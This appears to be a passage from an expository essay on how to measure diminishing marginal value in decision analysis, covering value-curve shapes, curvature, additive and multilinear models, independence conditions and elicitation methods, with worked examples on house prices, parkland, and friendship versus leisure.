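# Measuring how quickly the value of human goods diminishes

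## What diminishing returns in a value are, and why the shape matters

A value has diminishing returns when each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. A first close friend changes a lonely person's life much more than a twentieth does. A free evening means more to someone who has one a month than to someone who has one every day. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and decision analysts (who help people choose between options that differ in several respects) all use the idea. Its mathematical form goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 treated the value of money as growing with the logarithm of the amount.

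Few people dispute that most goods have diminishing returns. How fast the returns diminish is much harder to say, and it matters for many decisions. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) lists three uses for knowing the rate for income alone: adding up the costs and benefits of a public project when they fall on richer and poorer people, setting taxes, and measuring inequality. A person dividing a week between work, friends and rest also has to judge how quickly the value of each diminishes.

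### Components, curves and weights

A component is one of the things a person values, measured on its own scale, such as income in dollars a year or free time in hours a week. Decision analysts usually call it an "attribute". A component's value curve gives the value of each amount of it while the other components stay fixed. The slope of the curve is the marginal value, the value that one more unit adds. Under diminishing returns, the slope falls as the amount grows, so the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Mathematicians call this shape concave.

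To compare whole situations, the separate curves have to come together in one total. The standard way is the additive model:

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the amount of the first component, v₁ is its value curve and w₁ is its weight. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) sets out a normalised form in which every curve runs from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best, and the weights add up to 1. The model requires difference independence, which means that the value of a change in one component must not depend on the levels of the others.

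Weight and shape are easy to confuse because people express both by saying that something "matters a lot". A house purchase in *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) shows the difference. The buyer compares five houses by cost (£120,000 to £220,000), closeness to the city centre, character and floor area. On cost, the most expensive house scores 0, the cheapest scores 100, and a price of £180,000 scores 50. The first £40,000 off the top price is therefore worth as much to this buyer as the next £60,000. This change in the value of each pound saved is the shape of the curve, and it concerns cost alone.

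Each component's weight comes from comparing it with the others. Morton has the buyer imagine a house that is at its worst in every respect, and a fairy godmother who offers to improve one respect at a time from worst to best. The buyer chooses which improvement to take first, then judges how much each of the others is worth relative to it. If the full cut in cost counts as 1.00, the move to the centre counts as 0.85, the extra floor area as 0.50 and character as 0.30. Dividing each number by their total gives weights of about 0.38, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11.

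The shape of a value curve and the weight it receives can change independently. A buyer who valued every pound of savings equally would have a straight cost curve, but could still rank the full £100,000 saving first and give it the same weight. If the prices had run only from £120,000 to £180,000, the improvement in cost would have been worth half as much, so its weight relative to the others would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.50 with no change in the buyer's tastes. A weight always applies to a specific change from one amount to another, which is why Morton regards the question "which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" as ill-formed.

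### What the numbers on a value curve mean

A value curve has to show how much better one thing is than another, not just which is better, as a ranking does. Decision analysts call this extra information strength of preference. Smith and Dyer illustrate it with a young doctor who rates five American cities as places to live: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. Moving from Boston to San Francisco is worth 40 points to her and moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago is worth 15, so the first improvement is about 2.7 times as large.

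That factor is meaningful because it doesn't depend on her choice of zero and unit, which are arbitrary. If she doubles every score and adds 50, the two moves are worth 80 and 30 points, and the factor is still 2.7. But Boston's score, which was four times Chicago's, is now 170 against 80, a little over twice. The original scores therefore didn't show that she considers Boston four times as good as Chicago. Only ratios of differences stay the same when the zero and unit change, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, built their theory on such "preference differences" and showed that they yield what measurement theorists call an interval scale.

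A ranking alone, such as knowing that a person prefers more to less, doesn't determine the shape of the curve. If the doctor squares all her scores, the cities keep their order, but the first move is now worth 28 times the second. Similarly, x, √x and ln x all rank larger amounts above smaller ones, but x is a straight line and the other two bend. Smith and Dyer conclude that when analysts agree that a curve is "concave" or "linear", the words have meaning only if the numbers represent strength of preference.

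Some economists doubt that strength of preference means anything. A single choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if someone asked him to compare two improvements by strength of preference, he would ask what the question meant. One reply is to measure the improvement in money. If the doctor is indifferent between $100,000 a year in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, then Los Angeles is worth $20,000 a year to her. Smith and Dyer like the concreteness of this but note that it assumes a dollar is worth the same to her at every salary. If money itself has diminishing returns, a dollar represents a smaller improvement as she gets richer.

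There is a better reply, which I think is the decisive one for most practical purposes. It would be circular if it relied on introspection, but it does not need to.

Smith and Dyer explain that where an additive model fits a person's choices among combinations of goods, those choices determine every curve in the model, except for its zero and unit. Curves of different shapes lead to different trade-offs, which anyone can observe. Dyer also reports that people compare improvements quite willingly, even when no money is involved.

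### Three ways to state the shape

The midvalue point is the amount that splits a range into two parts of equal value. For the house buyer it is £180,000, whereas a straight line would put it at £170,000. The buyer finds this point by judgement, without a formula. Repeating the process for each part gives the points on the curve at one quarter and three quarters of the total value.

A second measure is the area under the normalised curve. When the amounts and values are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the area under a straight line is one half. For gains, the area under a concave curve is larger. *Ambiguity preferences for health*, a 2018 paper, uses this measure alongside a fitted formula. The buyer's cost curve, drawn as points gained against money saved with straight lines between the three scores, has an area of 0.55, which is a mild bend. This measure doesn't require choosing a formula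 first, and a badly chosen formula can distort the result. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) avoided formulas for this reason in *QALYs without bias?*, when they measured how 99 students valued additional years of life. However, quite different curves can have the same area.

Economists mostly prefer a third measure, the curvature η (the Greek letter eta):

η = −x v″(x) / v′(x)

In this formula, v′(x) is the marginal value at the amount x, and v″(x) is the rate at which marginal value changes as x increases. The minus sign makes η positive when returns diminish. η is the percentage by which marginal value falls when the amount rises by one per cent, and it is the same whether the amount is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. If η is constant, doubling the amount multiplies the marginal value by 2^(−η). After a doubling, one more unit is worth as much as before if η is 0, about 71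 per cent as much if η is 0.5, half as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between people, provided that one curve holds for all of them. With η = 1, as Layard and colleagues point out, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with an income of $10,000 as to someone with $100,000. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which British officials use to value future costs and benefits, assumes η = 1.0 but also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5, which would raise that factor of ten to about 20 and about 32.

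### The main families of curves

The power family has the same η at every amount:

v(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) for η other than 1, and v(x) = ln x for η = 1

The square root belongs to this family, with η = 0.5, apart from its zero and unit. So does the logarithm, with η = 1, which both Bernoulli and Hugh Dalton, a pioneer of inequality measurement, assumed for income. On a logarithmic curve every doubling adds the same value, so going from 1 to 2 adds as much as going from 50 to 100, and value has no upper limit. When η is above 1, value does have an upper limit. With η = 2, for example, the curve is 1 − 1/x, which approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it. When η is 1 or more, the curve also falls without limit as the amount approaches zero, so the lowest amount in the range has to be above zero.

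Over a range from 1 to 100 units, the measures compare as follows.

| Curve | η | Marginal value after the amount doubles | Midvalue point | Area under the normalised curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 100% | 50.5 | 0.50 |
| √x | 0.5 | 71% | 30.3 | 0.64 |
| ln x | 1 | 50% | 10 | 0.79 |
| 1 − 1/x | 2 | 25% | 2.0 | 0.96 |

With η = 2, the step from one unit to two is worth about as much as all the remaining 98 units together.

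The saturating exponential has a ceiling as well, but starts out almost straight:

v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/r)

The constant r sets the scale of the curve. At x = r the curve has covered 63 per cent of the distance to its ceiling, and each further r covers 63 per cent of what remains. Its curvature, η, equals x/r, so no single value of η describes the whole curve. It is 0.1 at a tenth of r, 1 at r and 3 at three times r. This shape may suit goods such as sleep or food, where the first units are about equally valuable and a person can then have enough.

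A piecewise linear curve consists of straight stretches that meet at chosen amounts. Between two neighbouring joints b and c it is

v(x) = v(b) + s(x − b)

where s is the slope of that stretch, and returns diminish if each slope is smaller than the one before. The house buyer's three scores give two stretches, worth 1.25 points per £1,000 for the first £40,000 saved and 0.83 points after that. Within a stretch η is 0, and all the bending happens at the joints. O'Reilly's *Piecewise Linear Single-Dimensional Value Functions*, an excerpt from a decision-analysis textbook, lists this type and the exponential as the two common ones. Its convenience is plain: it passes through whatever points a person gives.

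### Dividing 100 units between two goods

The bend in the cost curve doesn't change which house wins for the buyer. On Morton's scores and weights, the second house beats the runner-up by 173 weighted points to 149, and with a straight cost curve it would still win by 163 to 149. The curve's shape has far more influence when a person can divide something than when they must choose one whole option, as the house buyer does.

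Suppose someone has 100 units of a resource, perhaps hours in a month, to split between friendship and leisure. Both have the same value curve, v, weighted by 0.6 for friendship and 0.4 for leisure. If friendship gets x units, the total value is 0.6 v(x) + 0.4 v(100 − x).

If value rises in a straight line, each unit adds 0.6 when it goes to friendship and 0.4 when it goes to leisure, so total value is highest when all 100 units go to friendship.

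With logarithms, the marginal values are 0.6/x for friendship and 0.4/(100 − x) for leisure. At a split of 99 to 1, the marginal value of friendship is about 0.006 and that of leisure is 0.4, so moving units from friendship to leisure raises the total value. The total keeps rising until the split reaches 60 to 40, where both marginal values are 0.01.

With square roots, the marginal values fall more slowly, and the best split is about 69 to 31. For the power family, the ratio of the two amounts is (0.6/0.4)^(1/η). The split is 55 to 45 at η = 2, and the second share approaches zero as η approaches 0.

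If value is linear, the coefficients determine only which good gets everything. With coefficients of 0.51 for friendship and 0.49 for leisure, a difference hardly anyone could feel, the best split gives all 100 units to friendship. If value is logarithmic, the same coefficients give a split of 51 to 49. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, leisure gets 10 units if value is logarithmic and about 1.2 if it follows a square root. On any power curve with η above 0, the coefficients determine how large the smaller share is, but no positive coefficient reduces it to zero, because a good's marginal value grows without limit as its amount approaches zero.

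The saturating exponential lacks that guarantee. With the original coefficients, the best split is about 60 to 40 when r = 50, nearly the same as for logarithms, and about 70 to 30 when r = 100. When r = 250, the best split gives nothing to leisure, because the curve is so nearly straight over 100 units that the hundredth unit of friendship still adds slightly more than the first unit of leisure.

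## Choosing the components, units and ranges before asking

The split between friendship and leisure relied on the assumptions that a person valued these two goods, that hours measured both, and that the value of one didn't depend on the amount of the other. A person has to settle such points before answering any question about a curve, because a different choice can change the curve's shape even when the person's tastes stay the same.

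### Ends and means

The components should be things the person values for their own sake. Pummer (2017) calls such things "non-derivatively good" in *Lopsided Lives*. Mint chocolate chip ice cream is at most derivatively good, since its value lies in the pleasure it brings.

Money is valuable mostly for what it buys, so the shape of its value curve depends on how people use it. Suppose a person's first $1,000 a month pays for food and heating, worth 50 points, the next $1,000 for dental treatment, worth 20, and the third for restaurant meals, worth 5. Returns diminish because the person pays for the most valuable use first, even if every dollar within a use is worth the same. If the state starts to pay for dental treatment, the second $1,000 goes to restaurant meals and is worth 5 points instead of 20, so the curve flattens sooner.

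Means also create a risk of counting the same value twice. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) describes two houses that are alike, including in total cost, except that one costs more to maintain. A buyer who is indifferent between them values maintenance only as part of the total cost and shouldn't list it separately. Maintenance does belong on the list if the buyer would enjoy telling friends about the low bills, because the buyer then values it directly. Similarly, if a list counts the 20 points from dental treatment under health, the income curve has to leave them out.

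Friendship is harder to place, because people value it both for itself and for the pleasure it brings. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *The Best Things in Life*, lists pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship as separate goods. To draw a curve for friendship with the other four held fixed, a person has to imagine a tenth friend who adds no enjoyment, and few people can do that reliably. It is easier to count everything friendship brings, including pleasure, as part of its value, and to limit the pleasure component to pleasure from other sources. The two definitions can give different curves, so the person has to keep to one.

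People also leave components off their lists. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people listed more objectives, without a drop in quality, when they saw category names or when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. An omission can distort the curves for the remaining components. If security is missing, for example, a person will probably judge income partly by the security it buys.

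### The unit

Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, distinguish natural, proxy and constructed scales. Hours of free time are a natural scale. The number of messages a person exchanges with friends is a proxy for closeness, and a set of described levels, from "nobody to confide in" upwards, is a constructed scale. Keeney and Gregory say a scale should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable.

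*Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) defines a proxy as an indirect measure of an ultimate objective. When messages per day are a proxy for closeness, their value curve depends on both how much closeness the messages bring and how much that closeness is worth. If ten more messages a day bring hardly any more closeness, the curve for messages flattens even if the value of closeness rises in a straight line.

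The curvature η depends on the unit even when the scale is direct. Suppose that the value of a square garden rises linearly with the length of its side, and therefore with the square root of its area. For the same person and the same gardens, η is 0 when size is measured in metres of side and 0.5 when it is measured in square metres. If the side runs from 2 to 10 metres, the midvalue garden is 6 by 6 metres, which is halfway by length. Its area is 36 square metres, well below the halfway area of 52.

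For power curves there is a general rule. If x = z^k, a curve with curvature η in x has curvature

1 − k(1 − η)

in z. For the garden, x is the side, z is the area and k is 0.5. A logarithm stays a logarithm whatever k is, because η = 1 makes the second term zero. A person who values every square metre equally has η = −1 in metres of side, which means increasing returns.

Moving the zero point of the scale also changes η. If the value of free time is logarithmic in hours a week, η is 1 at ten hours. Someone who counts only the hours beyond a guaranteed eight would record the same ten hours as two and get an η of 0.2.

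None of this changes which garden the person prefers. But when someone divides a resource, the curve has to use the unit they divide it in. A buyer who splits a plot between two gardens divides square metres, so 0.5 is the right figure.

Friendship could be measured by the number of friends, the hours spent with them or how close they are. A sixth friend may add little while greater closeness to the first still adds a lot, so a claim that friendship has diminishing returns needs to specify the unit. Fun could be measured in hours of enjoyment, or in hours multiplied by intensity. For achievement, *The Elements of Well-Being* follows Hurka in ranking extended and difficult achievements above narrow and easy ones, setting aside any pleasure, friendship or learning they bring. Drawing a curve requires knowing how much greater one achievement is than another, as well as their order, which is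 all this ranking provides.

Ratings from 0 to 10 may already include the diminishing returns being measured. If people rate their friendships by how much good the friendships do them, value rises in a straight line with the rating by construction, and the diminishing returns appear in how ratings change with hours. Health scales often work this way deliberately. Abbas notes that analysts commonly build them by asking how many years of healthy life would be worth as much as a longer time in a given condition.

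### The range

People need to know what the bottom and top of a range stand for. "Two free evenings a month for the next five years" is clearer than "little free time". The period matters as much as the number, and Morton warns against directly comparing a facility that delivers benefits over five years with one that delivers them over a hundred. He also advises including a "do nothing" baseline, especially when people can choose several options together, because without one the results can depend on arbitrary features of the model. For a person's own life, the obvious baseline is the amount they have now.

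The width of the range affects how bent a curve looks. The logarithmic curve from 1 to 100 units had its midvalue point at 10. From 50 to 100 units, the midvalue point is about 71, close to the 75 of a straight line, and the area under the normalised curve drops from 0.79 to 0.56, although η is still 1. Few people can tell 71 from 75 by judgement, so someone who asks only about amounts close to the present one could easily mistake a logarithmic curve for a straight line. A wider range makes the bend visible, but it includes amounts that the person has never had, and the amounts in a question can shift the answers. A sensible compromise is a range from the worst to the best amount that the decision could produce.

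When changing the range changes the weight, as it did for the house prices, how much the weight changes depends on the curve. Extending the top from 100 to 1,000 units makes the whole improvement about ten times as large if value is linear, but only one and a half times as large if it is logarithmic.

### Testing whether separate curves exist

Drawing one curve for free time assumes that the curve has the same shape whatever the person's health, income and companionship. Decision analysts check this assumption with independence conditions.

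Preferential independence means that a person's trade-offs among some components don't depend on the levels of the rest. To test for it, one could ask, "For you, $300 more pay just makes up for two fewer free evenings a month. Would it still do so if your health were much worse?" Smith and Dyer explain that with three or more components, an additive model of a person's choices exists if and only if every group of components passes this test.

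With only two components, there is no third to vary, so additivity is tested with the Reidemeister condition instead. Suppose that for a person on $2,000 a month, a raise to $2,300 would exactly make up for going from 6 free evenings a month to 4, and would also exactly make up for going from 12 to 8. On $4,000 a month, a raise to $4,600 would exactly make up for going from 6 evenings to 4. The person is then asked whether, on $4,000, the raise to $4,600 would also exactly make up for going from 12 evenings to 8. In an additive model the answer has to be yes, because both losses of evenings offset the same raise at the lower salary and so must be equal in value.

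Morton shows how the condition can fail for a house buyer. If he pays a low price, he has money left for parties, so he values extra floor space. If he pays a high price, he can't afford parties, and the extra space only means more cleaning.

Passing these tests shows that an additive model can reproduce the person's choices, but not that its curves measure strength of preference. Smith and Dyer call an additive function measurable when its totals rank whole situations and the differences between those totals rank improvements. Following Dyer and Sarin, they give two more conditions that, together with preferential independence, guarantee this. Difference consistency requires that if a person prefers x to y, going from any worse situation to x is a bigger improvement than going from that same situation to y. Difference independence has to hold for at least one component, and can be tested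 by asking, "Is going from four free evenings to eight as big an improvement when you have nobody to spend them with as when you have close friends?"

Smith and Dyer show what goes wrong without difference independence by inventing a person whose measurable value function is

v = q × √l × u(c)

Here q is the quality of the person's health, from 0.2 to 1, l is the number of years lived, up to 50, and u(c) is the value of yearly consumption. Trade-offs between any two of these don't depend on the third, so preferential independence holds. Difference independence fails, because better health adds more to a long life than to a short one.

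An analyst asks this person which level of health gives half the improvement from 0.2 to 1. The natural answer is 0.6, since value rises linearly with q while the other two stay fixed. But the additive model of this person's choices needs a midvalue point based on trade-offs, which is the level m for which the person would give up as many years to go from 0.2 to m as from m to 1. If the person starts with 50 years each time, m is 0.447 and they would give up 40 years for each improvement.

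An additive model that uses 0.6 can rank lives wrongly. With consumption fixed and equal weights on health and length of life, five years in perfect health scores 0.66 in such a model, and 32 years at a quality of 0.5 scores 0.59. On the person's own function, with u(c) set to 1, the scores are about 2.2 and 2.8, so the longer life is better.

Taking logarithms of the product gives a correct additive model, ln q + 0.5 ln l + ln u(c), which ranks all lives exactly as the product does, provided that no amount is zero. For this person, the curve for health is straight (η = 0) when it represents strength of preference and logarithmic (η = 1) when it represents choices in an additive model. The earlier reply to economists who doubt strength of preference therefore has a limit. The curves that fit a person's choices measure how large the improvements are only when difference independence holds.

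In practice, analysts seldom check. Smith and Dyer cite a study for the US Air Force with 134 attributes, in which the project teams agreed on the shape of each curve before assessing any points on it. They know of only one application of the full trade-off procedure, and they doubt that even its participants thought about the other component.

### When the tests fail

The simplest remedy is to redefine the components. Morton cannot value "coffee" without knowing whether he will also get "milk", so he combines them into one option. Free evenings and company could become "evenings with friends" and "evenings alone", if the value of each doesn't depend on the other.

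Where redefinition doesn't work, a formula can include the interaction. The quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to measure the benefit of treatment, multiplies the length of life by a factor for its quality. Ten years at a quality of 0.8 count as eight years in full health. As Morton points out, a life extension of zero length has no value however good the health, but an additive model would still give it points for excellent health. To find the factor, an analyst can ask how many years in a condition would be worth one year in full health. An answer of 1.25 years gives a factor of 0.8.

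For two components, a more general formula is the multilinear form:

v = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + k₁₂v₁v₂

The three constants add up to 1. If k₁₂ is positive, each component adds more when the other is plentiful, and economists call the two complements. If k₁₂ is negative, each can partly replace the other. With more components the formula has a term for every combination, so ten components need 1,023 constants. Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, also give a multiplicative form that needs far fewer:

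1 + kv = (1 + kk₁v₁)(1 + kk₂v₂) … (1 + kkₙvₙ)

The multiplicative form has one constant for each component, which together determine k. Ha and Haddawy state the additive and multiplicative forms for utility under risk, a function that analysts infer from choices between gambles. For strength of preference, Smith and Dyer explain that preferential independence justifies one of these forms if "weak difference independence" also holds. This means that the ranking of improvements in a component by size must stay the same at every level of the other components, though the sizes themselves may change.

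### Telling diminishing returns from complementarity

Haybron (2023) describes Andreas, a guitar builder with a terminal diagnosis. He has had close, loving relationships and has no regrets about his professional achievements, but he was rarely happy, and he wonders whether he missed a more well-rounded life. One possible explanation for his doubt is that further achievement and love added little because he already had plenty, while even a little happiness would have added a lot. Another is that achievement and love are worth less without happiness.

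The same ambiguity affects the view that a world with much friendship and no fun is bad. Suppose both goods run from 0 to 100. One model adds two equally weighted square-root curves. The other uses straight lines in the multilinear form, with k₁ = k₂ = 0.3 and k₁₂ = 0.4.

| | Additive, square-root curves | Multilinear, straight curves |
|---|---|---|
| Value of friendship 100, fun 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
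| Value of friendship 50, fun 50 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gain from raising friendship from 0 to 100 when fun is 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The same gain when fun is 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Midvalue point of friendship at either level of fun | 25 | 50 |

Both models rank the balanced world above the lopsided one, even though friendship has no diminishing returns in the second model. A person's dislike of lopsided worlds therefore doesn't show that any good has diminishing returns for them.

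It helps to ask first whether the midvalue point of friendship moves when the amount of fun changes. If it does, friendship has no single value curve. For example, if the value of the world were the smaller of the two amounts, the midvalue point of friendship would be 10 when fun is 20 and 50 when fun is 100. But the goods can still be complements if the midvalue point stays fixed, as the multilinear model shows. The person therefore also has to say whether raising friendship from the bottom of its range to the top is an equally large improvement at both levels of fun. If it is, the additive model fits and the curve alone explains the dislike of lopsidedness. If the improvement is larger when there is more fun, the goods are complements, and the curve may be bent as well.

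Pummer's argument about lopsided lives depends on the same distinction. He looks for a theory on which a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain can't become extremely good, however much friendship and knowledge it contains. One proposal caps how much goods other than pleasure can contribute to any life, which amounts to diminishing returns with a ceiling. Another makes the cap depend on the life's pleasure and pain, which is complementarity. In his example, 5 units of these goods contribute 300 points to a life, 200 units contribute 999, and 20 million units contribute 999.999. Both proposals fit these figures, because every life in the example has 100 units of pleasure and no pain.

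Pummer finds it implausible that millions of extra units should count for almost nothing when the difference between 5 and 200 units counts for so much. This objection applies to curves with a ceiling, not to logarithmic ones, but on a logarithmic curve enough friendship could outweigh any finite amount of pain. If the ceiling is removed only for lives with less than a certain amount of pain, a tiny difference in pain could make an enormous difference to the value of a life. Pummer takes these difficulties as support for hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

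### Hurka on balance

Hurka holds that a balance of different goods can itself make a life better. *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987) presents this view with indifference graphs, whose curves join combinations of equal value. The worth of a further unit of one good relative to another depends on how far the person has already achieved each. Such graphs can't show whether balance itself adds value or each good separately diminishes in value, because the product of two amounts and the sum of their logarithms have exactly the same indifference curves.

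In *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, Hammerton treats balance as contributing value separately from the quantity of goods. He compares an exceptional moral leader, who has little time for knowledge, art or love, with someone who achieves a moderate amount of all of these. Both lives contain the same total quantity of goods, but he judges the well-rounded one better for the person living it. Whether this judgement supports a separate value for balance depends on the unit. If a unit of knowledge means a certain amount of learning, diminishing returns could explain the judgement. If it means a certain amount of value, diminishing returns are already counted in the unit, and only balance is left to explain it.

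Hammerton's numbers make the alternatives easier to test. He finds it plausible to prefer 5 units each of two goods to 3 of one and 8 of the other, although the second life has the larger total. An additive model with equal weights and logarithmic curves also ranks the first life higher, but only narrowly, since 5 × 5 is more than 3 × 8. With square roots, the second life scores higher, by 4.56 to 4.47. A more controversial preference is for 5 and 5 over 5 and 10, where the second life has more of one good and no less of the other. Diminishing returns can't produce that preference, because extra units still add some value on any rising curve. It requires a penalty for imbalance, and Hammerton leaves open whether such a preference is ever justified.

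The midvalue question can detect a penalty of this kind. Suppose a life's value is the sum of the amounts of the two goods minus half the gap between them. For a good that runs from 0 to 10, the midvalue point is 3.3 when the person has 5 units of the other good, and 5 when they have 10.

The wording of the question also matters, because it may change what people are judging. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall asked who would want the origin of species to have gone undiscovered so that Darwin could keep enjoying Wordsworth. Darwin reportedly told a daughter that if he had his life again, he would read a few lines of poetry every day. Hammerton thinks both were right. On his account, the meaning of a life depends only on the total quantity of goods in it, while how well it goes for the person also depends on their balance. The same person could therefore produce different curves when asked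 "How good would this be for you?" and "How meaningful would this make your life?"

Even for someone who values balance, dividing time equally may not be best. A person who spreads effort thinly may achieve little in anything, though concentrating on one pursuit also has drawbacks. Hurka concludes that the best life for most people is moderately specialised. That conclusion depends partly on how much a person achieves per hour of effort, so a curve plotted against hours will reflect the effects of practice and fatigue as well as the value of the achievements.

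## Asking a person to compare increments

A person who has chosen a component, a unit and a range can begin to answer questions about the curve. In the simplest questions, the person compares one increase in the component with another, or with an increase in something else. These comparisons involve no risk, whereas answers to questions about gambles also depend on the person's attitude to risk.

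Suppose someone is judging how good a city is to live in as its public parkland varies from 0 to 8 hectares per thousand residents, or 0 to 80 square metres per person. Housing, taxes and everything else about the city stay the same.

### Splitting the range at its midvalue

Midvalue splitting, which Morton calls bisection, begins with the kind of question the house buyer answered about price. For parkland, the analyst could ask, "A city goes from no parkland to some amount, and later from that amount to 8 hectares. Which amount would make the two improvements equally large?" If the person answers 2.5 hectares, the analyst gives 0 hectares a value of 0, 2.5 hectares a value of 0.5 and 8 hectares a value of 1. The analyst then asks the same question about the range from 0 to 2.5 hectares to find the amount worth 0.25, and about the range from 2.5 to 8 hectares to find the amount worth 0.75.

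Analysts usually propose an amount and change it until the person finds the two improvements equal. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, describe two successive reductions in rent and ask for which one a tenant would accept the larger increase in commuting distance. The midvalue point is the rent that separates the two reductions when the tenant would accept the same increase for each. This question is sure to give the same answer as asking directly which reduction is the greater improvement only if difference independence holds. It didn't hold for the hypothetical person in Smith and Dyer's example.

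Three answers are enough for a rough curve, although it may take several proposals to reach each one. The task is still demanding because the person has to keep three amounts in mind and compare the two gaps between them. An error in the first answer also affects the other two, which use it as an endpoint.

### Two curves through one midvalue

A single midvalue fixes the shape only after someone has chosen a family of curves. With a power curve, v(x) = (x/8)^a, the answer of 2.5 hectares means that

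(2.5/8)^a = 0.5

so a = ln 0.5 / ln 0.3125, which is about 0.60. The curvature η is 1 − a, or 0.40, at every amount.

The saturating exponential, rescaled to reach 1 at 8 hectares, is

v(x) = (1 − e^(−x/r)) / (1 − e^(−8/r))

No simple formula gives r, but trial and error puts it at about 4.8 hectares. The textbook *Multi-objective Decision Analysis* reads r off a chart instead. In one of its examples, the midvalue of a range from 0 to $250 million is $50 million, or 0.20 of the range. The chart gives an r of 0.305 of the range, about $76 million. For parkland, the midvalue is 0.31 of the range and r is 0.60 of it. On the parkland curve, η rises from about 0.2 at 1 hectare to 1.7 at 8 hectares.

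| | Power curve, a = 0.60 | Saturating exponential, r = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount worth 0.25 | 0.8 ha | 1.1 ha |
| Amount worth 0.5 | 2.5 ha | 2.5 ha |
| Amount worth 0.75 | 4.9 ha | 4.5 ha |
| Value of the first half hectare | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Value of the last two hectares | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Area under the curve | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The area under the curve isn't enough to distinguish the exponential from the power curve, so the quarter and three-quarter points are needed. Answers of 1.1 and 4.5 fit the exponential, and answers of 0.8 and 4.9 fit the power curve. Answers of 0.8 and 4.5 fit neither, and straight lines between the stated points would then represent them better than either formula.

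The answers have to be fairly precise, because the gaps between the predictions are only 0.3 and 0.4 hectares, or 4 to 5 per cent of the range. If the person rounds to the nearest half hectare, both curves give a quarter point of 1, and only the three-quarter point distinguishes them. Choosing the wrong curve causes limited error within the range, since the curves never differ by more than about 0.07, but they diverge above 8 hectares.

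### When the answers conflict

The analyst checks the three points for consistency by asking the person whether going from 1.1 to 2.5 hectares is as large an improvement as going from 2.5 to 4.5. It must be if 1.1, 2.5 and 4.5 hectares are worth 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

Suppose the person says that the step from 2.5 to 4.5 is smaller in value than the step from 1.1 to 2.5. The amount halfway in value between 1.1 and 4.5 must then be below 2.5, and when the analyst asks for it directly, the person says 2.2. The person has now given two answers, 2.5 and 2.2, for the same point. Sun and colleagues have the person revise the first midvalue. The best way to do this is to return to the whole range and ask whether going from 0 to 2.2 is as large an improvement as going from 2.2 to 8. If the person agrees, 2.2 replaces 2.5. The analyst then needs to ask the quarter and three-quarter questions again,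 because the old answers split the ranges on either side of 2.5.

If a person stands by both 2.5 for the whole range and 2.2 for the middle of it, the analyst should ask why. The person may have imagined that parks take land from housing once a city has 4 hectares or more, so that the later questions were no longer about parkland alone. If no reason emerges, keeping both figures is more honest than averaging them. On a power curve they give an η of 0.46 and 0.40 respectively, and many decisions will be the same with either.

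### Building the curve from equal steps

The standard difference procedure moves from one end of the range to the other in steps of equal value. The analyst chooses a first step, such as 0 to 1 hectare, and asks, "Starting from 1 hectare, how much parkland would the city need for the next improvement to be just as large?" The answer becomes the starting point for the next question, and so on up to 8 hectares. If reaching 8 hectares takes N steps, each step is worth 1/N of the total value. The last step will often overshoot 8, and the analyst may have to begin again with a slightly different first step.

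These questions distinguish the two parkland curves better than the quarter points do. After a first step of 1 hectare, the power curve gives the next two amounts as 3.2 and 6.3 hectares, while the exponential curve gives 2.3 and 4.0. The first answers differ by 0.9 hectares, about three times the difference at the quarter point.

The method's weakness is that errors build up. A person who overshoots at one step starts the next from the wrong place, and nothing limits the error as the fixed endpoints do in midvalue splitting. Working down from 8 hectares as well as up from 0 shows how large the accumulated error is.

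### Rating amounts directly

In direct rating, the person gives each amount a score between 0 for the worst and 100 for the best. Morton suggests making the scores vivid. The house buyer imagines waking up to find the house moved from the outermost zone of the city to the centre, then imagines it moved only to the middle zone, and says what fraction of the happiness from the first move the second would bring. An answer of two thirds gives the middle zone a score of 67. To check this, the analyst asks whether moving from the outermost zone to the middle zone brings twice as much happiness as moving from the middle zone to the centre.

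For parkland, the question would be, "If going from nothing to 8 hectares is an improvement of 100 points, how many points is going from nothing to 1 hectare?" The power curve implies 29 points, and the exponential curve implies 23. This method is the quickest because it needs only one answer for each amount. Many people resist putting numbers on feelings, so Morton advises giving them time to talk through their reasons first. In a group, he has each member write down a score privately before the group compares and discusses the scores.

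Someone who answers quickly may rescale the amounts without expressing any preference. If they give 4 hectares a score of 50 because 4 is half of 8, the curve will be straight whatever they value. Morton makes the same distinction between a value curve and a normalisation of the scale.

### Using words instead of numbers

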